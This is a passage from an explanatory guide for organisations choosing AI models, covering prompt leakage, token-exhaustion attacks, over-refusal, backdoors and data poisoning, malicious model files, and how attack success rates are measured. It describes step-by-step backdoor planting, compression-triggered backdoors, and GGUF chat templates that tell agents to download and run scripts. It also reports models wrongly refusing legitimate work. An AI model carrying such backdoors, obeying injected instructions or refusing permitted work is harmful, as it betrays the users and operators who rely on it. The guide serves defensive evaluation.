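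Li and colleagues also show that similarity scores can mislead. In one example, the real instruction was to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events, while the supposed copy was an instruction to refuse to do so. The copy scored 84 out of 100 on one common measure and nearly 97 on another. A version with the right meaning in different words scored only 27 and 87. Zheng and colleagues used a different measure, which may share some of this weakness.

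A leaked prompt can make later attacks easier. In Li and colleagues' tests, prompts recovered by their method helped follow-up attacks more than prompts recovered by older methods, by an average of 30.5% for agents and 6.0% for chatbots. According to Invicti, OWASP has therefore widened its entry on leaked system prompts to cover all hidden content in the model's input, including tool descriptions and retrieved policies. OWASP advises assuming that users can discover all of it.

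For the insurer, that means keeping passwords and the £2,000 limit for automatic payment out of the model's instructions. A fraudster who learned the limit could keep every claim just below it. Ordinary software can apply the limit after the model finishes, so the instructions don't need to include it. Resistance to extraction should then matter little in choosing between candidates.

### Running up the bill

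A user can run up a bill with a single crafted request, because the cost of a language model's answer depends largely on how many tokens it generates, and reasoning models generate many that the user never sees. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* treats copying a model as part of the same weakness, because copying also relies on an application that allows unlimited use.

In *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*, Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026) added natural-looking text to ordinary questions to make models work inefficiently. The table shows the average number of tokens generated per question, including hidden reasoning.

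| Model | Ordinary question | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,936 | 14,785 | 7.64 times |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4,017 | 22,270 | 5.54 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,445 | 22,510 | 5.06 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 699 | 2,230 | 3.19 times |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3,340 | 8,478 | 2.54 times |

The largest single increase was more than 200-fold. Gemini had the largest average increase, but it generated about a third fewer tokens under attack than Qwen or DeepSeek. An adopter comparing candidates should multiply each model's tokens under attack by its price. If the insurer allowed each visitor 20 questions an hour, an attacker could make DeepSeek generate about 450,000 tokens instead of 89,000.

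Outsiders can also run up the cost of using a model. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack called OverThink, which plants decoy puzzles in public content that a model will read. The model uses up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens but still answers correctly, so the user may notice only a delay.

According to Invicti, OWASP advises limits on tokens and automatic stops for agents that use too much, besides a limit on spending. If the whole service shares a single spending limit, an attacker who uses it up takes the chatbot offline for everyone. Limits per visitor help, though anonymous visitors can return under new identities. Turning off reasoning would also save tokens, but without it Grok 4.1 Fast was about twice as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

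### The price of refusing

Training and filters that make a model more cautious can help it resist jailbreaks, but they can also make it refuse legitimate requests, which researchers call over-refusal. An insurer's customers have to describe thefts, fires, injuries and deaths, so a model that avoids these subjects would fail at its main job.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how often 52 models made either of two mistakes: answering dangerous prompts and refusing harmless ones. Biologists wrote 398 prompts that models should refuse for the general public and 144 harmless ones, some deliberately close to the boundary. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model refused even half. Most models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and every model answered at least 75% of them.

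The most cautious models answered fewer harmless prompts, but the ones they wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. The trade-off can also change. After Google added refusals at the API level, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, and it answered just as many harmless ones. In the same three months, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts.

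LatchBio found that over-refusal was a bigger problem in specialised work. The models with stricter refusals often blocked legitimate tasks such as designing cancer vaccines, except for Grok 4.6, which blocked none. The two findings are compatible if professional biology requests fall near the boundary between harmless and harmful more often than most of SecureBio's harmless prompts do. An adopter's own requests may also fall near that boundary, so a low general rate of over-refusal is only mildly reassuring.

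A high refusal rate also doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks. SecureBio tests models with direct requests for dangerous information and has not yet added jailbreaks. A refusal can also be partial. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with "safe-completion" to give as much help as is safe instead of simply declining. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that several groups of researchers soon got around it.

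The insurer can measure over-refusal by running a few hundred real customer questions through each candidate, including questions about arson, fatal crashes and stolen cars. It should use the same instructions and filters as in its jailbreak tests. Otherwise it might choose a configuration for its security and then have to loosen it when customers complain about refusals.

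## Weaknesses carried in the weights, files and training data

Some weaknesses are already in a model when the adopter receives it. The insurer's photograph classifier would come as a file from a small supplier, and someone could have tampered with its training examples, its weights or the code that loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with code, which is ordinary malware, from backdoors in the weights. A backdoor in the weights needs no malicious code, so a malware scanner won't detect it.

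### How a backdoor works

Suppose a dishonest employee of the supplier wants to help a friend defraud the insurer:

1. The employee picks a trigger that honest claimants will hardly ever produce, such as a green sticker in one corner of the windscreen.
2. They add the sticker to a few hundred training photographs of undamaged cars and label these "damaged".
3. The supplier trains the classifier on all its photographs. The ordinary ones teach it to recognise damage, and the altered ones teach it to treat the sticker as damage.
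4. The insurer tests the classifier on past claims. None of them shows the sticker, so the classifier scores as well as a clean one.
5. The friend puts a green sticker on an undamaged car, photographs it and files a claim.

A language model with a backdoor might write insecure code or answer requests it would normally refuse when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. An attacker can download an open-weight model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result under a new name, all without access to the developer's training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a way to plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly.

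Ordinary tests reveal very little about whether a model has a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 backdoored language models, built for the study, with clean models trained on the same data without the poison. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Scores on one benchmark, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10 points, but an adopter without the matching clean model could not detect this.

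### How much poisoned text it takes

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

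To test data poisoning, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

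Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Developers normally train a model much further before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The largest model in the study is also small by current standards. Planting a simple backdoor takes little text, but nobody has shown that one planted this way would last into a finished commercial model.

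The same study's fine-tuning experiments are more directly relevant to adopters. With Llama 3.1 8B, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The pattern was the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on years of correspondence therefore can't rely on the honest letters to offset the hostile ones. It has some protection if the model learns only to write the replies, because its own staff wrote those, whereas the attacker in the experiments controlled both the request and the answer.

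### What detectors can find

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up a US intelligence community research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. The programme developed two main kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computation but did better as models grew. According to the report, traditional methods are computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs. The insurer's image classifier is an easier case, although a detector built for images often fails on text.

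*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed by Microsoft researchers, that shortens the search for a backdoor's trigger. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model often continues with text from its training. The scanner does this under 510 settings and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then puts the most suspicious strings in front of ordinary questions to see whether the answers change sharply.

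The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. However, its last step measured only these two behaviours, so a tester would need a new measure for a backdoor that, for example, slants financial advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed trigger phrases, and their largest model had 14 billion weights.

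The method fails if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned examples well. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They instead train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts related to the trigger ranked far higher than chance for all eight planted backdoors they tested. This approach requires a clean model to start from and test prompts near the trigger's subject. The researchers added a few such prompts by hand, which an adopter who suspected nothing might not think to do.

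Other detectors examine only the weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tests one on LoRA adapters, which are small files of changes that a user applies to a base model. The detector separated clean from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy in three model families, but it was trained on known examples of both, so it may do worse on new kinds of attack. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in its tests, but it also flagged two of six clean models, apparently because their training had used smaller steps. A correction removed these false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that can work without a clean model for comparison, but the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" rather than "clean".

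Triggers based on meaning are the hardest to find. Hughes and colleagues built one attack in which any discussion of a particular person made the model write negatively about that person. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful behaviour to the kind of situation that triggers it, and succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Poisoned training data is also hard to filter out if the trigger reads naturally. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), a GPT-4 judge caught as few as 5–8% of poisoned prompts written by an AI agent.

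Hughes and colleagues also tried every string in a pool of about 24,000, and the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. But they had put the trigger in the pool themselves, so an adopter would probably do worse. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean. If a scan does recover a working trigger, that is an excellent reason to reject the candidate, because Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem.

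### Files that run code

A model file can also contain malicious code that harms the computer loading it. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can store code as well as data, and loading a pickle file runs that code. *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle models were still common on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and that their monthly downloads were rising.

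Hugging Face scans pickle files for a list of dangerous functions, but attackers can use functions that aren't on the list. The security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had missed. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the scanner checks that a file is valid before looking for malicious code, but the loader runs each instruction as it reads it. Malicious code at the start of a broken file can therefore run before the loader reaches the error.

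Safetensors, a newer format, stores only numbers and a description of them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) says this prevents code execution entirely, but it protects the adopter only against code hidden in the weights file. A repository may also contain an old pickle copy of the model, or Python scripts that the loading software will run if the user allows it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to such scripts, which stole passwords and keys before the software read any weights. A second fake model from the same account had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

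GGUF is a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. Each GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that assembles the prompt before every reply. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. In some, a phrase in the user's message made the template add a hidden instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. This works like a backdoor, but a scanner that reads only the weights would miss it because the weights are clean.

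Two of the five models carried a Windows program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that loading software does not read. Days after uploading the first model, the attacker changed both models' templates so that they asked users to run a command that unpacked the program. Safetensors would have prevented the hidden program, because its loader rejects files with extra data, but it would not have prevented the poisoned template. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has disabled the five models and that one copy remained on another service, Ollama. Five is a tiny number among millions of models, but a scan for these particular tricks would not detect others.

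### Impersonation and the available checks

An attacker can also pass off a malicious repository as a famous one. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model with an almost identical description and a script that installed password-stealing software. The copy was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a count the attackers had almost certainly inflated. Popularity is poor evidence that a repository is genuine, so an adopter should instead follow a link from the developer's website.

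When first loading a model, the adopter can choose Safetensors where possible, block the repository's own scripts from running, and use an isolated computer that holds no passwords. The adopter should also read the chat template and keep a copy of the exact version tested, since anyone who had checked the two GGUF models on the day of upload and downloaded them again later would have received the altered templates.

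If the developer signs its files, the adopter can confirm who published them and that nobody has changed them since. A signature doesn't show what the developer trained into the weights. A provenance record helps with that by listing the base model, the training data and everyone who modified the model. Its value depends on how honest and well informed its writer was, and a supplier that started from someone else's model may know little about that model's history. The insurer should ask its supplier for this record, including who labelled the training photographs.

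### What the adopter's own changes do

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ten harmful examples were enough to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and that harmless examples also weakened refusals, though less. This is probably because the new examples reward the model for complying and contain few refusals. Some people also remove refusals on purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 such models in July 2026, tagged with words like "uncensored". An adopter can't assume that a modified copy of a well-known model refuses what the original refuses.

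An adopter can also activate a backdoor by modifying the model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning triggers the backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors that depend on a user merging the model with another. Such a model can behave normally when the adopter tests it before making these changes.

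Compression creates a similar risk. To fit a model on cheaper hardware, adopters often store each weight with fewer digits, so many different original values round to the same compressed one. If compression rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can use this freedom as follows:

1. The attacker trains a harmful model and works out its compressed weights.
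2. For each compressed weight, they calculate the range of original values that would round to it.
3. They retrain the uncompressed model to behave well, keeping every weight within its range.
4. They publish the uncompressed model, which passes its tests. An adopter who compresses it gets the harmful version back.

Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a model that writes insecure code only after it is compressed, and they extended the attack to the GGUF format in 2025. The attacker must anticipate the compression method, but most adopters use one of a few standard methods.

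Compression also doesn't reliably destroy existing backdoors. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model. Deleting half of the attention heads, one type of component, roughly halved the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals, from about 21% to 10% of test requests. It also lowered the models' score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. With backdoors that made the model's tone negative, removing 90% of the weights ruined the models' general ability and raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

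The insurer should therefore test the fine-tuned and compressed version it will run. A developer's published results for the original model don't cover that version.

### Getting the data or the model out

A language model can reproduce passages from its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted long passages from an early version of ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one token many times. Their own scanner relies on the same weakness. If an adopter uses an unmodified general model, the leaked text is mostly someone else's. The risk becomes serious if the insurer fine-tunes a model on claimants' letters and medical reports and then lets the public question it. The insurer could avoid most of the risk by leaving those files out of training and having ordinary software check who is asking before it gives the model the one file needed for the claim.

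In a membership-inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. They compare the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on similar records it has never seen. This matters where being in the data is sensitive, as with a model trained only on patients with one disease or on suspected fraudsters. It matters little for a general language model trained on much of the public web. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that the attacks mostly did barely better than guessing against such models.

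An attacker can copy a model through its API by sending many inputs and training a new model on the answers. This copying does little harm to an adopter unless it offers its own specialised model to customers or depends on a detector that attackers want to practise evading. The insurer's photograph classifier is hard to copy as long as each query requires filing a claim.

### Hosted and open-weight models compared

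The same facts can count for or against a candidate, depending on which attacks worry the adopter.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for backdoors | Only the developer can scan the weights | The adopter can scan the weights |
| Control of versions | The provider can change or withdraw the model | The model stays the same until the adopter changes it |
| Attacker's access | Usually queries only | White-box, if the attacker learns which model it is |
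| Safeguards | The provider often runs some | The adopter must add them |
| Unsafe files | The adopter loads no model file | The adopter must check every file |
| Confidential data | Passes through the provider's computers | Can stay on the adopter's computers |

Adopters who can inspect a model's weights have an advantage, but today's detectors are limited, and few adopters have the skills to use them. Microsoft notes that its scanner can't test models available only through an API. For those models, adopters have to rely on the developer's own checks and any assurances they can get by contract.

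Control over the model version seems a more dependable benefit. An adopter that runs its own copy can repeat a test next year on exactly the same model. But the adopter also keeps every known weakness until it installs something better, whereas a developer that hosts the model can respond to a new jailbreak for all its customers at once.

White-box access matters most for attacks that someone can prepare in private, such as adversarial photographs. Fine-tuning gives an open-weight model some secrecy, because an attacker who downloads the base model has only an approximate copy. However, attacks prepared on one model sometimes work on another. The insurer would have this partial protection if it bought the photograph classifier and retrained it privately.

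For the email agent, resistance to prompt injection probably matters more than weaknesses in the weights, files or training data. The Claude and GPT models did clearly better than the others in Gray Swan's competition, so a hosted model looks the safer choice if the insurer can accept sending claimants' data to a provider. A self-hosted model could be a reasonable choice for an internal summariser of confidential files, since few outsiders can attack the summariser and the files would stay on site.

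## How attack success is measured

An attack success rate is a fraction, and testers have a lot of freedom over what to count and what to divide by. An injection that works on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Two suppliers could therefore honestly report 1% and 63% for the same email agent, one measuring success per attempt and the other per 100 attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such pairs of figures to a drug trial that gives three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another. Both figures may be accurate, but comparing them doesn't show which treatment is better.

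### What a tester has to decide

The meaning of a published rate depends on several decisions by the testers:

- what the attacker has to achieve
- who or what judges whether the attacker achieved it
- whether to count attempts or test scenarios
- how many attempts the attacker gets
- what the attacker knows about the target
- which safeguards are running

The goal a test sets for the attacker may be harder or easier than the one an adopter worries about. Gray Swan's competition counted only attacks that stayed hidden from the user, which roughly halved the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other tests count harmless answers as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier jailbreak study had written to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's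 policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The number of attempts can matter more than the attack. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues analysed, a new jailbreak succeeded against a Llama 2 model on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established method. But the new method got 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the established method got one response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

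*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every one of several attempts works, so the measured success rate falls as the number of attempts rises. This measures how reliable an attack is, which matters less to an adopter whose attackers need to succeed only once.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes between knowing the model's weights and knowing the agent's exact task. Against the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, a black-box attack, which doesn't use the weights, succeeded in 45.2% of cases. A white-box attack, which does use them, succeeded in only 24.1%, because the method was unstable on a reasonable computing budget. Injections designed for many possible tasks also did at least as well as injections written for one known task. An adopter therefore shouldn't assume that a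 test labelled "white-box" used the strongest attack, or that the insurer's agent is safe because outsiders can't see which claim it is handling.

Safeguards can reduce a high attack success rate to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports browser tests in which 29.7% of attempts succeeded against another model, Mythos 5, without safeguards. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines detectors on incoming content with a check on outgoing actions.

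### Mistakes by the judge

Ordinary software can reliably check whether some attacks succeeded. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks, checks after each run whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. Judging whether an answer is harmful is much harder, so testers often leave that to another language model, which makes mistakes.

A judge's mistakes can make two equally safe models look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks on each model succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first model, the judge recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. On the second, it recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures.

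Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this error with other models. An adopter comparing candidates should therefore have a person check a sample of the judge's decisions for each candidate.

Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the scoring. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to make a model output a particular phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which earned a high score because models tend to echo repeated text. That score didn't measure the strength of the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

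### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

People often apply this formula to a published average, which can greatly exaggerate the risk. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 that used injections meant to make an agent do one of five harmful things. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt. The formula predicts a rate of nearly 100% for at least one success in 25 attempts, but the actual rate was 80%.

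The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives the chance of at least one success in n attempts, is inaccurate when p is an average over scenarios with different success rates. Suppose an agent has two tasks, and an injection works 20% of the time on one and never on the other. The average is 10%, so the formula gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The actual chance is 89% on the first task and zero on the second, an average of 45%.

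A tester who makes too few attempts at a scenario can underestimate its chance of success. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict how many would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Estimating each request separately gave predictions that were wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and almost always too low. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 61% of the time. The tester then records its chance as zero, although it is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts.

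Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 1.66 points by estimating how the chance of success varies across all requests, including those that have not yet succeeded. In their model, the share of requests that have never succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on the attack, the model and the judge. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value.

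More attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals in a request worked less often on the first attempt than adding text written by a specially trained model, but by 15 attempts the random changes had worked on more requests. The insurer should look for success rates at the number of attempts its attackers could make, which is hundreds for someone sending emails.

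### Where the attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded

Anthropic tested its models as coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In the table, "thinking" means step-by-step reasoning, and "probes" are Anthropic's injection detectors. The "expected" column shows the result of applying the formula to the rate per attempt, as if all scenarios were equally vulnerable. The other figures are Anthropic's.

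| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios expected | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 13 | 27 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% | 8 | 22 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 23 | 40 | 2.09% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 38 | 40 | 4.11% | 26 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% | 7 | 19 | 0.09% | 5 |
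| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.29% | 6 | 18 | 0.13% | 5 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 8 | 24 | 0.41% | 11 |

For Opus 5 with thinking, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts is about 45 successful attacks. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, each of the 40 scenarios would have had a 67% chance of at least one success, and about 27 scenarios would have had one. Only 13 did, so the risk was concentrated. About 1.7% of attempts succeeded in those 13 scenarios, and none succeeded in the rest.

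Successes were even more concentrated when Opus 5 operated a computer through screenshots. With thinking on, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, nearly the same rate as in coding. But all of the roughly 15 successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. An adopter whose planned use resembles that scenario faces about 14 times the published risk, though the risk may be very low for uses that resemble the other scenarios.

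Adopters should therefore ask for results by scenario. CAISI recommends breaking results down by the attacker's goal as well, because some goals do much more harm than others. The five attacker goals it used ranged from sending an innocuous email to downloading and running a malicious program.

The two ways of counting can give opposite results. With probes, the success rate per attempt against Mythos 5 fell slightly, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably didn't make the model easier to attack, so the rise is more likely due to chance. Small differences elsewhere in the table may also be due to chance.

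The model's settings can matter more than such differences. With thinking enabled, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tests but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in browser tests.

Shade had trained on these same 40 scenarios, which a real attacker could not do. But it had trained against earlier models, so an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

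### What zero successes can prove

For its browser tests, Anthropic built 129 environments containing attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each. With auto mode on, none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. The true rate could still be above zero, because a test of limited size can miss a rare weakness.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common vulnerable environments could still be when a test finds none. If a share p of all similar environments is vulnerable, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 129 environments, 3/n is about 2.3%, so if more than 2.3% of similar environments were vulnerable within ten attempts, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one.

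Further attempts in the same environment add much less information than an attempt in a new one, because once one attack works in an environment, others often do too. Without auto mode, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking, all in just 11 environments. If the attempts had been independent with equal odds, the successes would have been spread across about 40. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give an upper bound of 0.23%, but only by treating ten attempts in one environment as equally informative as one attempt in each of ten environments.

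Even the 2.3% bound applies only to environments like the ones Anthropic chose, and to attackers with ten attempts.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set takes few resources to run and treats every candidate the same, but a developer can learn to block the attacks in it without making the model much safer against new ones. CAISI showed this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the attacks supplied with AgentDojo better than its predecessor had; the strongest worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's tasks and tried them on others. The strongest of these worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so the attackers didn't need detailed knowledge of each setting.

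In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose a suitable attack for each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Attack success rose from as low as 1% to over 95% against two defences that reworded or marked up the prompt, and from 2% to 96% against Meta's SecAlign training. The automated attacker that Chen and colleagues used had much less success against a SecAlign model, so even a result from an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker.

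Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while at least one participant succeeded in each of them. This compares one program with many people, but an adopter's agent may also face many attackers.

These figures show that a determined attacker can break the defences, not how often ordinary attackers will. For example, the automated search used against filters had access to the filter's confidence score, which somebody emailing the insurer would not have. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their rates for different defences are not comparable, because the tests differed.

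*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". An attacker may know how the defence works and design an attack around it, or may keep revising an attack after seeing the results. Knowledge of the defence made a difference against MELON, which runs an agent a second time on a dummy task to see whether it still takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with it. An adopter should ask whether the testers' attacker knew about the defence, saw its responses, or both.

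Since these studies, Anthropic has replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times, and it now cites Nasr and colleagues when explaining why it tests with adaptive attackers. CAISI later worked with Gray Swan on its competition. In January 2026, CAISI was still developing ways to measure the security of agents, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked for public comments to help.

Newer defences also do better. He and colleagues trained three models so that at most 10% of attacks succeeded against each, when an automated attacker could revise each attack about 250 times. Without this training, 92.5% of attacks succeeded against the weakest of the three. However, the attackers were small models with no instructions about the new defence, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

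### The same attack thousands of times

He et al. found that a collection of thousands of successful attacks, like those suppliers often report using to test a model, may contain only a few ideas. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working injections and broke 68.75% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33.39%.

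The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tests and the other copy in 27.5%. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of three further comparisons, which used a different training method, a different model or both.

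He and colleagues think the tools had become stuck repeating the same tricks. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it earns more reward by repeating it than by looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

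To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe how each injection redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies for each tool. They measured how well each list accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. The lists stopped improving on this measure early in the run, although the tools kept finding working injections. When the researchers instead rewarded an attack tool for new strategies, it found even more injections (8,299). Training on these produced a more resistant model than training on either of the other collections, so a large collection is not in itself a bad sign.

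The experiment covered only 40 tasks, so the difference between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 hijacked tasks compared with 11. As Zorz notes, the researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. Still, if a candidate resists 5,000 versions of one trick, the adopter has good evidence about that trick and very little about others. The adopter should ask how many distinct methods a test included, and whether the testers removed duplicates by method or only by wording.

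### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when nearly every candidate gets close to the best possible score. It can still reveal an unusually weak model, but it can't distinguish between the good ones. Anthropic reports that its models have saturated most public tests of prompt injection. It has stopped reporting results for one called Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases.

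Anthropic replaced it with the 15-attempt Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The testers removed duplicates and chose attacks that worked on many models. A single attempt succeeds against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time, so this test may soon stop being useful too. The success rate within 15 attempts is ten times as high, which leaves more room to see differences between models.

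An adopter who sees a score near zero should check how other models did on the same test. If an old or weak model also scored near zero, the test was probably too easy. This is one reason to include a model with known weaknesses when testing candidates.

### The work that still gets done

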